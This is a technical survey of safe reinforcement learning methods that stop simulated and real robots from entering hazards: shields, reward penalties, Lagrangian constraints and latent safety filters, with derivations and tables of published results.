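Atari agents choose from a short list of moves, whereas robots usually control continuous quantities such as motor force. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applies AMBS to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot must reach a series of targets while avoiding hazardous areas, using only camera images.

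The original method gave erratic results. According to the researchers, the task policy steers the robot straight towards the target through a hazardous area, the shield makes the robot brake, and the task policy then steers it towards the same area again. The task policy learns only from reward, so it isn't trained to go around the hazard. This mattered less in the Atari games because safe play also scored well.

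They solved this by giving the task policy some information about danger. The simplest version subtracts the predicted cost from the reward during training. A second version also reduces how much the policy learns from rewards earned through actions that raise the risk, and a third reduces how much it learns from simulated futures that contain a violation. The next table compares the simplest version with an unshielded DreamerV3 agent with an adaptive cost penalty. The figures are averages over five training runs.

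| Task | Violations, penalty only | Violations, AMBS | Reward, penalty only | Reward, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.15 | 17.32 |
| PointGoal2 | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.78 | 10.64 |
| CarGoal1 | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.23 | 8.87 |

This is better evidence than the Atari results because it comes from several runs and the tasks involve a real conflict between speed and safety. AMBS reduced violations by 43% to 63%. It also learned more slowly, and in PointGoal2, the hardest task for the simpler of the two robots, it earned a third less reward. None of the agents had finished learning that task when training ended. In a PointGoal1 run ten times as long, the simplest version of AMBS became unstable, while the other two remained stable and earned about as much reward as the unshielded agent.

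The 2024 paper also revised Theorem 2 to measure model error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which suits continuous states and is closer to what Dreamer's training reduces. The divergence must be at most ε² ÷ (2n²) in every state, or 0.0000045 with the published settings. This corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.0015, half the earlier limit. The stricter limit makes the guarantee much stronger in the earlier example of a danger that the model leaves out. At 0.0015 per step, the danger amounts to a 4.4% risk over 30 steps. For the true risk to reach 10%, the model must then predict a risk of almost 6% from other causes, in which case the chance that only 5 of 512 futures fail is less than one in a million.

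### Checking whether the agent can still recover

AMBS simulates what would happen if the task policy stayed in control, so it can block harmless actions. Suppose the agent in front of the floor panel is about to read its sensor, and its task policy would then cross whatever the reading. About 10% of the simulated futures end in a fall, so the shield blocks the reading, although reading the sensor is safe and the agent could still decide not to cross. After the shield blocks an action, the agent is safe only if the backup policy is good enough, and AMBS doesn't test that.

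The shield in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead accepts an action if the backup policy could take over immediately afterwards and still keep the risk low. Under this test the agent may read the sensor, because a backup policy that stays put has no risk of falling. Their shield based on Gaussian processes, published earlier the same year, makes a similar check but needs designers to supply the backup policy. In RECREG the agent learns the backup policy by minimising the probability of ever committing a violation. The penalty for a violation is the same whenever it occurs, so the backup policy gains nothing by postponing it.

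RECREG also limits the risk over the whole run. For each step t, designers set a limit εₜ on the risk that the agent would face if it took the proposed action and the backup policy then took over. These limits must sum to at most ε, the total risk allowed. For an episode of T steps, the simplest choice is ε/T at each step. The guarantee requires the backup policy to be safe enough from every starting state and the shield's risk estimates to be correct. AMBS doesn't limit the total risk, so an agent can accept a small risk in one window after another.

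RECREG can also enforce rules about sequences of states, such as the hot-water tank's minimum valve times, because it adds the current state of each rule's automaton to the environment's state.

Dividing the risk over the steps makes the shield more cautious than the total limit requires. Suppose an episode at the floor panel lasts three steps and the total limit is 3%, or 1% per step. The shield blocks the agent from crossing after one "sound" reading, when the risk is 2.7%, even though reading the sensor used none of the 3%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield that allows some risk can't keep both strong guarantees of classical shields, on safety and on leaving the agent as much freedom as possible. The paper constructs shields that keep the safety guarantee, but these require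 a model of the environment.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove their main results for environments with a finite number of visible states. RECREG can use known transition probabilities, estimate them from experience, or learn the risk of each action without a model. Only the first option guarantees safety from the start of training. For larger problems, they combine RECREG with DreamerV3, using simulated futures and safety critics as in AMBS. This version reliably reduced violations and earned good rewards compared with similar DreamerV3 agents, but its guarantee holds only if the world model is correctly calibrated.

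A limit for the whole run makes that condition harder to meet. A total risk of 10% over 1,000 steps leaves 0.01% for each step. To confirm such a small risk with 95% confidence by sampling alone, a shield would have to simulate about 30,000 futures without a violation before every action. A critic can estimate the risk without that many simulations, but its error would have to be well below 0.01%.

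## The label as a penalty in the reward

Shields use safety labels to predict violations. A simpler method treats the label as a second reward signal. Whenever the label is "unsafe", the agent receives a negative number instead of its usual reward.

He and colleagues call the penalty in latent shielding intrinsic punishment. The agent also receives it when the shield overrides an action, so the policy gradually stops proposing actions that the shield would block, and the shield intervenes less often. But the agent receives the same penalty when an override is mistaken, so it can learn to avoid harmless actions if the shield is poorly trained.

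If the penalty is too small, some violations increase the agent's total reward. In He and colleagues' grid world, the reward was 100 for reaching a target, −1 for an ordinary move, and −40 for entering a red square. On the fixed layout, unshielded agents earned an average of 13,148 over 500 steps, or about 26 per step. At that rate, a shortcut through one red square that saves two moves gains about 53, which exceeds the extra penalty of 39 compared with an ordinary move. That may partly explain why these agents still entered red squares after training, although some of those violations may have been errors.

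### How large the penalty must be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a sufficient penalty, C, for environments in which the agent sees the state and every action has exactly one outcome. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives −C at every step. Once a violation becomes inevitable, it occurs within H steps.

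The derivation compares the best possible result of a mistake with the worst possible result of staying safe. After a mistake, the agent can collect at most r_max for H steps before the penalties begin, so its discounted total is at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] ÷ (1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe for ever collects at least r_min ÷ (1 − γ). Mistakes never pay if even the best of them earns less than this, which requires

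C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γᴴ − r_max.

The table applies the bound to rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99 and converts C into a single penalty at the moment of the violation. The last column extends the argument to environments where the agent can keep collecting rewards after the violation.

| Most steps from mistake to violation (H) | Penalty at every later step (C) | Single penalty, violation ends the run | Single penalty, run continues |
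|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 111 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 273 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 | 15,220 |

Discounting makes the required penalty grow exponentially with the delay. A penalty that arrives 500 steps after the mistake has only 0.7% of its full weight when the agent chooses the action.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, note that applying the penalty before the violation can reduce how large it must be. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, do this by penalising each action in proportion to its predicted risk, which they assume rises steadily before a violation. If the predicted risk starts at zero and actions count as dangerous above 50%, their bound on the weight is about 27 for a 500-step path, compared with 151 in the table. With only safety labels, however, the agent must first learn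 to predict the risk.

These bounds cover the worst case, and a smaller penalty is often enough. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, in deterministic environments with a visible state, any penalty above some finite size makes the best policy both safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be preferable in practice, because a very large one can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems.

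Thomas and colleagues used their bound in an algorithm called SMBPO, which learns a model of the environment, trains the agent on ten-step simulations, and recalculates C from the rewards seen so far. In five runs on each of four simulated legged robots, SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four model-free safe learning algorithms, with far fewer violations. When the researchers fixed C at larger values, violations fell further but the agent learned its task more slowly. SMBPO can check whether any simulated state is unsafe because the designers supply the rule for labelling states and the agent sees the state. If the state were hidden, the agent would have to predict the labels.

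Many algorithms, including the one SMBPO extends, also reward the agent for keeping its actions random, which helps it explore. Such an agent gives every action a nonzero probability, so no finite penalty rules out violations. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty still makes each dangerous action as unlikely as designers want and ensures that the agent's most likely action is safe. If designers increase the reward for randomness, they must also increase the penalty.

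### Learning the penalty from experience

The bound of Thomas and colleagues depends on H, which designers rarely know. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) propose a penalty that the agent can estimate itself. They study undiscounted tasks in which every run ends in a goal or an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

Their chain-walk example has an unsafe state one move from the start and a goal two moves away. Every move costs 1. Without an extra penalty, the best policy is to enter the unsafe state, because this ends the run after one move instead of two. The goal is the better choice only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

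The general formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. The controllability K measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For any two policies, one can find the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as chance takes over. The reward at unsafe states, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the Minmax penalty, is then

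min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D ÷ K},

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. In the chain-walk, R_min is −1, R_max is 0, D is 2 and K is 1, which gives the correct threshold of −2.

With more randomness, the formula can give a much larger penalty than necessary. Suppose that in the chain-walk, the chosen action has the other action's effect 40% of the time at the start, and the agent fails to move on 40% of the time at the halfway state. K drops to 0.2 and the formula gives −10, but comparing the two policies' expected rewards shows that any value below about −2.7 is enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues originally described their formula as the exact threshold. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in a poster also titled *ROSARL*, instead give upper and lower bounds on the threshold and state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard.

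Their learning algorithm avoids calculating D and K by tracking the lowest and highest rewards the agent has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. A state's value is the total reward the agent expects from there on. At each violation, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is smaller. This requires only safety labels and works with any algorithm that estimates values. The penalty can grow but never shrink, so a single bad value estimate can inflate it permanently.

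They tested the method in a harder version of Safety Gym's PointGoal1, in which any collision ends the run. They added the learned penalty to a standard algorithm, TRPO, and compared it with plain TRPO and two constrained algorithms, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, both with a cost limit of zero. Over ten runs, TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often than the other three but earned less reward. The robot could sense its distance to nearby objects, so this test provides little evidence about hidden dangers.

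In the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the penalty is the difference between the lowest and highest estimated values. This adds no settings for designers to tune.

### Penalties when the state is hidden

An agent that can't see the state weighs a penalty by its belief. If it assigns probability q to an action causing a violation, a penalty of C lowers the expected reward by only qC. On the floor panel, crossing earns 10 if the panel is sound and costs C if it is weak. It is better than staying put when

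10(1 − q) − Cq > 0, or C < 10(1 − q) ÷ q.

To keep the agent from crossing, the penalty must therefore exceed ten times the odds that the panel is sound. Each "sound" reading quadruples those odds, so the threshold rises from 90 before any reading to 360, 1,440 and 5,760 after one, two and three "sound" readings.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to environments with chance outcomes. If a risk-free alternative exists and the lowest reward is zero, their calculation gives

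C > r_max ÷ (qγᴴ) − r_max,

where q is the lowest probability with which a dangerous action leads to a violation within H steps. With r_max = 10 and no discounting, this matches the floor-panel formula. In a deterministic environment with a visible state, q is always 1. With a hidden state, q can be arbitrarily small, and then no finite penalty is enough. If the agent could read the sensor as often as it liked, even a penalty of a million would not forbid crossing for good, because crossing would become worthwhile after seven more "sound" readings than "weak" ones.

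An infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem either. *The Weakest Link* (2026) analyses penalties that grow without limit. If the best policy still has a finite value, it meets the constraint with probability 1. If no policy can meet the constraint, every policy's value is minus infinity. At the floor panel, an infinite penalty therefore has the same effect as a constraint that allows no risk. If the agent had to cross, a 1% risk and a 90% risk would both have a value of minus infinity, so it would have no reason to prefer the smaller one.

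With a finite penalty, the agent therefore weighs risk against reward. The next table shows how an agent allowed to read the sensor three times would respond to different penalties for falling.

| Penalty for falling | When the agent crosses | Runs that end in a fall | Average reward before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | always | 10% | 9.00 |
| 1.4 to 22.5 | unless all three readings are "weak" | 4.9% | 8.93 |
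| 22.5 to 360 | after at least two "sound" readings | 1.0% | 8.06 |
| 360 to 5,760 | after three "sound" readings | 0.08% | 4.61 |
| Above 5,760 | never | 0% | 0 |

The penalty learned by *ROSARL* would probably be too small here. Because the agent can always stay put, its expected return is between 0 and 10, so with accurate value estimates the penalty would be about 10. The agent would then cross unless all three readings were "weak". Accidents and estimation errors during training could push the penalty higher, but nothing ensures that it reaches the level designers want.

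Large penalties for rare events also make learning slow. Suppose the penalty is 5,760, so that crossing after three "sound" readings is worth zero on average. Over 576 such crossings, the agent has a 37% chance of never falling, and it would then estimate the value of crossing at 10. If it fell twice, its estimate would be about −10. *CSPO* (2026) describes the same problem in deep reinforcement learning, where large penalty coefficients can make the training updates noisier and the agent too cautious.

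A penalty can also be hard for a network to represent. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses a method that penalizes the agent for all its accumulated cost at the moment it exceeds its budget. The reward drops abruptly at that point, and the network that estimates future reward has to reproduce the drop.

### One reward signal or two

Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend using a single signal by appealing to the reward hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. Under this hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. Designers who add a separate cost have to specify a cost function and a limit, and they need an algorithm that handles both. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that designers should improve the reward instead.

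Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning generally, though they accept them for softer preferences. Their main objection is that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than the resulting level of safety. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise interprets the coefficient as how heavily a violation counts against the reward. Designers who want a particular level of safety must therefore search for the right coefficient, and each attempt can take a full training run. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding a coefficient that made at least half of a neural network's parameters zero took seven training runs, whereas a method that handles the constraint directly can do it in one.

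Sometimes no penalty coefficient produces the required level. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals the limit, but minimising cos x + c sin x leads to one end of the range whatever the value of c.

Something similar happens at the floor panel if designers allow falls in up to 3% of runs. As the penalty rises past 22.5, the share of runs with a fall drops from 4.9% to 1.0%. At exactly 22.5, crossing and not crossing have the same expected reward after one "sound" and two "weak" readings. Crossing about half the time after those readings would meet the 3% limit exactly, but the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer this to always crossing.

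The level of safety can also change without anyone noticing. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent crosses only after three "sound" readings and falls in 0.08% of runs. If designers later raise the reward for crossing from 10 to 100 but keep the same penalty, the agent crosses after two "sound" readings out of three, and falls become 13 times as common. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports a related effect in an environment with holes, where the researchers needed a larger penalty coefficient to get similar results after they lowered the cost of a hole. Ramirez and colleagues add that designers can relax a requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning, whereas everyone can see a change to a stated limit.

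The case for a single signal is strongest when designers want no violations and the agent can see how to avoid them. In theory, any large enough penalty then works, so designers don't have to find an exact value. *ROSARL* aimed for zero violations in its experiments. When the state is hidden, most useful actions may carry some risk, so designers have to accept some risk and the exact size of the penalty matters.

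A fixed penalty has one advantage over a cap on the expected cost of a whole run. The cap averages the risk over all possible readings, so it sometimes allowed the agent to cross the floor panel at a 31% risk. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent never crosses when the risk exceeds about 1%, whatever other readings it might have received. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a method that adjusts the coefficient during training until the model meets a stated limit. This makes the limit explicit, but if the limit is a cap on expected cost, it still averages the risk over all possible readings.

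## The label as a separate cost, safety value or predicted risk

An algorithm that adjusts the penalty during training has to record violations separately from the task reward. The most common method adds up violations as a cost and limits the total. Other methods learn how bad the worst future moment will be, or predict the risk of each action directly.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

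The standard way to enforce a limit on expected cost uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, as the penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm looks for the policy π and multiplier that solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E_π[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] − λ (E_π[Σₜ cₜ] − d),

where cₜ is 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise, and d is the limit. In practice it alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current λ, as if λ were a fixed penalty, and then it measures the cost and changes the multiplier:

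λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)),

where η is a small learning rate. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it.

Suppose the agent at the floor panel may read its sensor three times, and designers allow falls in 3% of runs. As calculated earlier, the best policy falls in 4.9% of runs if the penalty λ is just below 22.5 and in 1.0% if it is just above, so λ keeps rising and falling around 22.5. If the agent always switches to the best policy for the current λ, it spends about half its training with each policy, and its average fall rate is close to 3%. But designers are left with whichever of the two policies the agent has when training stops. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillations among the method's weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to settings and the fact that it limits cost only on average.

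Setting the limit to zero doesn't guarantee safety. The measured cost can't be negative, so λ never falls, but λ stops growing whenever the agent commits no violations. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two standard constrained algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, still produced violations with a limit of zero, and attributes this to their reliance on trial and error.

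### Constrained learning from images

Hogewind and colleagues adapted the Lagrangian method to agents that see only camera images. Their algorithm, Safe SLAC, learns a world model that also predicts the cost of the next step. A reward critic Qʳ estimates future reward from the latent state z, and a safety critic Qᶜ estimates future discounted cost. For each recorded step, the safety critic learns to match

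c + γ Qᶜ(z′, a′),

where z′ and a′ are the next latent state and action. The policy then learns to maximise

Qʳ(z, a) − λ Qᶜ(z, a),

plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.

Safe SLAC updates λ from the actual, undiscounted cost of each training episode. Hogewind and colleagues chose this because, when they used the safety critic's estimates instead, the estimates were so biased that the agent never learned a safe policy. They blame this partly on how little of the environment the agent could see.

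Safe SLAC was tested on six Safety Gym tasks, with three training runs each and a cost limit of 25 per episode. It learned a policy within the limit in nearly every task. In DoggoGoal1, the average cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the learning rate of λ made the agent much safer but reduced its reward, so designers still have to tune that rate. In PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box that blocks its camera, the agent stayed safe but made little progress, while agents with other sensors earned far more reward.

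LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm that also learns from images, assumes the worst cost among several versions of its world model and so leaves part of its budget unused. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA in PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and trained for a million steps in about 10 hours instead of 13. In PointGoal2, it needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA. These results date from 2022, and the limit was lenient because it allowed an agent to spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazard. Training also began with 60,000 steps of random actions, with nothing to protect the agent.

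Researchers have since applied the Lagrangian method to much larger models. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one in a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes. They wrote rules for five kinds of danger: getting stuck in corners, touching hazardous equipment such as a lit stove, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. Avoiding the last requires memory, so the policy receives a series of recent observations.

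Zhang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each broken rule. If a rule concerns a sequence of events, they assign the cost to the last step, even if the robot made its mistake earlier. They leave finding a better way to assign such costs for future work. The table compares their model with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains VLAs mainly for task performance.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cumulative cost, FLaRe | Cumulative cost, SafeVLA |
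|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rates rose slightly. But the robot still had an average cost of about 8 when fetching objects, so the constraint did not eliminate violations. The robot also had to incur costs in simulation to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains VLAs on future costs predicted by a video world model.

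### Keeping the worst moment instead of the sum

A sum of costs counts violations but doesn't show how close the agent came to one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses a minimum instead. It starts with a margin ℓ, a number that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value is the lowest margin the agent will encounter from now on if it does its best to stay safe:

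Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}.

If the safety value is negative for every available action, a violation is inevitable.

For example, a robot cuts across the corner of a hazardous area in four steps. The margin is the robot's distance from the edge of the area, and it is negative inside the area. The table is for the case where the robot has no other route and there is no discounting.

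| Step | Label | Margin in metres | Total cost from here on | Lowest margin from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0.5 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | unsafe | −0.2 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | unsafe | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | safe | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the robot spent ten steps in the area instead of two, the total cost would rise to 10, but the lowest margin could still be −0.3. If it drove around the area, the total cost would be 0 whether it passed 10 centimetres or 2 metres away, but the lowest margin would be 0.1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The lowest margin therefore suits a rule that forbids every violation, and the total cost suits a rule that allows violations up to a budget.

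Safety labels don't include distances. If the margin is +1 for "safe" and −1 for "unsafe", its minimum shows only whether a violation will occur.

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute the safety value inside a world model. Their latent safety filter works as follows:

1. A world model learns from recorded images and actions, which should include some failures.
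2. A classifier learns the margin from safety labels on the recorded images. Its training pushes the margin above a small positive number for safe images and below the corresponding negative number for unsafe ones.
3. A critic learns the safety value in simulated runs that start from recorded observations, together with a backup policy that maximises it.
4. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If its safety value is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

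In the third step, the robot learns the backup policy without further contact with the real environment, so it commits no new violations. Like RECREG, the filter checks whether the robot could still recover after an action.

To make learning stable, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}.

The discount limits how far ahead the filter can detect danger. Suppose the margin is +1 in safe states and −1 in unsafe states, and unsafe states are permanent. A state from which a violation is inevitable in k steps then has a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is negative only up to k = 68, so a filter with a threshold of zero would miss an inevitable violation 69 steps away.

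Averaging over chance outcomes can also hide risk. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation uses the average of their values. Crossing the floor panel has a value of −1 if the panel is weak and +1 if it is sound, so if the probability that it is weak is q, the average is 1 − 2q. A threshold of zero would allow crossing at any risk below 50%. Nakamura and colleagues used thresholds of 0.4 and 0.3 in their robot tests, which in this example would allow risks of up to 30% and 35%. They note that designers could make the filter more cautious by averaging only the worst outcomes or taking the worst of several samples.

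In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle using camera images and its heading. The filter classified 0.3% of states as safe when a collision was inevitable, and 2.1% as unsafe when the car could still avoid one. Its backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 recoverable starting positions, compared with 246 for a policy that saw the full state. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter also rejected states from which the car could escape only by turning right.

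In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with SQRL, which used the same world model and classifier but learned a discounted risk of violation instead of a minimum. SQRL's target is c + (1 − c) γ Q(z′, a′), so it stops adding costs after the first violation. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

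| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Safe but not lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filters differed by at most four violations, which could be chance. They differed more clearly in how often the robot finished its task, since the stricter SQRL threshold stopped it in 70% of runs. Setting a threshold on a discounted risk is hard because the value mixes probability with delay. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps away has the same value as a 37% chance of an immediate one. But the published comparison includes only one threshold for the latent safety filter, so it doesn't show whether that filter is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

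The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The cameras couldn't see where the Skittles were inside the bag. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 in which the robot spilled sweets, and labelled the images by hand. They then trained a deliberately unsafe policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag. This policy often spilled about 85% of the bag without the filter, but with the filter it spilled less than 5% in all but one of the runs with a spill. The filter didn't make a well-trained policy worse.

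### Why binary labels give abrupt values

A filter that switches to a backup policy can prevent a spill and still ruin the task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted the filter to correct the robot's action only as much as necessary. Their filter, LatentCBF, looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, a_backup) − ε),

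where a_backup is the backup policy's action and α is between 0 and 1. The robot may thus give up part of its safety value at each step, but not all of it at once.

The safety value needs to distinguish slightly risky actions from very safe ones. A classifier trained on binary labels gives almost the same margin to every safe state, and the margin drops sharply at the boundary with unsafe states. A safety value computed from this margin changes in the same way, so nearly all actions look equally safe until the robot is about to lose its last chance to recover.

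The researchers prove a bound on how steep the safety value can be. Let L_ℓ be the steepest slope of the margin, and L_f the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. If γL_f < 1, the slope of the safety value is at most

L_ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γL_f)}.

A smooth margin therefore guarantees a smooth safety value. In their experiments, the researchers also found that a steep margin gives a steep value, but the theorem doesn't prove that this always happens.

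Their remedy uses the same binary labels. During training, they take points on straight lines between safe and unsafe latent states and penalise the margin if its slope there differs from a chosen number. This gradient penalty, which comes from research on image generators, makes the margin decline gradually from safe to unsafe states. The labels still contain no information about distance, so the decline reflects how the world model arranges its latent states, which may not match physical distance to danger.

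LatentCBF also trains the critic on equal amounts of data from the backup policy and the task policy. A critic trained only on the backup policy's actions has few examples of the actions that the task policy proposes, so its estimates for those are poor.

In a simulated driving task, the gradient penalty reduced the margin's largest one-step change by 86% without making the classifier less accurate. The average correction was 45% smaller than with a switching filter based on the same smooth margin, but this overstates the improvement because the smooth margin had made the switching filter's corrections larger. Compared with a switching filter trained without the gradient penalty, corrections were only about 15% smaller (1.1 instead of 1.3).

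The benefit was much clearer on the Skittles robot, which ran 60 trials per method. The unfiltered policy spilled in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A switching filter and a version of LatentCBF without the gradient penalty prevented every spill, but the robot failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials. The full LatentCBF also prevented every spill, and the robot succeeded in 80% of trials.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) computes a graded margin from the similarity between the current latent state and an image of the failure. After training, a user can supply an image of a different failure for the filter to avoid instead. Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold and bounds how often the similarity measure misses a failure, but the bound doesn't cover errors in the safety value.

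### Using the safety value in training

Tayal and Nambi use the safety value to decide what a VLA learns from each state. The policy learns only from the task reward if the value for its action is above a threshold, and only to raise the safety value if it is below. The trained policy works without a filter. The method still has a multiplier, but it affects learning only in states below the threshold.

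A vision-language model scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and a function converts the scores into a margin. To fit this function, the researchers need one label per episode, stating whether anything unsafe happened, which they copy to every image in the episode. Copying mislabels many harmless images, but the function has only two parameters, so it can't fit individual labelling errors.

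In five simulated environments, the method's cost was 21% to 74% lower than SafeVLA's. The share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation rose by 13 percentage points on average, but was still only 32% to 68%.

One set of experiments used a binary margin instead of the graded one, with +1 for safe states and −5 for collisions. The table shows safe success rates, with average costs in brackets.

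| Environment | Binary margin | Graded margin |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 31% (2.8) | 54% (6.9) |
| Home navigation | 65% (1.6) | 68% (1.4) |
| Fetching objects | 60% (7.1) | 49% (5.5) |
| Robot arm reaching | 25% (1.2) | 45% (3.5) |

The binary margin made the robot too cautious in two environments, where both costs and success rates were much lower. Tayal and Nambi explain that this margin gives no warning before a collision, so the policy switches to safety too early. The choice of −5 may also have contributed. By the earlier calculation, a state k steps from an inevitable collision has a value of 1 − 6γᵏ with these margins, which turns negative much further ahead of the collision. In the fetching task, the binary margin gave more successes but also a higher cost.

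Another experiment kept the graded margin and critic but used the safety value as an ordinary penalty in every state. In TurtleBot navigation, this reduced the safe success rate from 54% to 33% and raised the cost from 6.9 to 7.8, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA. Most of the reduction in cost therefore seems to come from the new critic and margin, and most of the gain in success from separating the two kinds of learning.

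### Predicting the risk of each action

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* predicts only whether an action is likely to cause a violation soon, whereas the costs and safety values above account for violations far into the future. It does not use a belief or a world model. Below, o is a summary of a short window of recent observations and actions, and ρ(o, a) is the predicted risk of action a.

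The method also trains several critics to estimate future reward. Let Q⁺ be the highest of their estimates and Q⁻ the lowest. The gated value is

Q_gate(o, a) = (1 − ρ(o, a)) Q⁺(o, a) + ρ(o, a) Q⁻(o, a).

The agent considers only actions with a predicted risk of at most R_max and takes the one with the highest gated value. If every action's predicted risk exceeds R_max, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. During training, the predicted risk also reduces the reward.

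Suppose the critics' estimates for crossing the floor panel range from 6 to 10. At a risk of 2.7%, the gated value is 0.973 × 10 + 0.027 × 6 = 9.89, and at 10% it is 9.6. At 31%, the agent is not allowed to cross if R_max is 0.25, the default for glucose control. The gate has only a mild effect, because Q⁺ gets at least 75% of the weight for any action this limit permits. If the critics agree with one another, the gate has no effect, however risky the action. Most of the protection must therefore come from the risk limit and the reduced reward.

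The method comes with a bound on how far its values can be from those of an ideal controller that remembers the full history and knows the true risks. With γ as the discount and W as the length of the window, the error is at most

LCκᵂ ÷ (1 − γ)² + |λ − λ*| ÷ (1 − γ) + λ* × O(1/√n) ÷ (1 − γ).

The first term accounts for observations older than the window. L measures how strongly rewards and measurements depend on the hidden state, and the method assumes that the influence of older observations on the belief shrinks at least as fast as Cκᵂ, for some κ below 1. The second term accounts for the difference between the weight λ on predicted risk and its ideal value λ*. The third accounts for errors in the risk predictor, which shrink as the number n of labelled examples grows.

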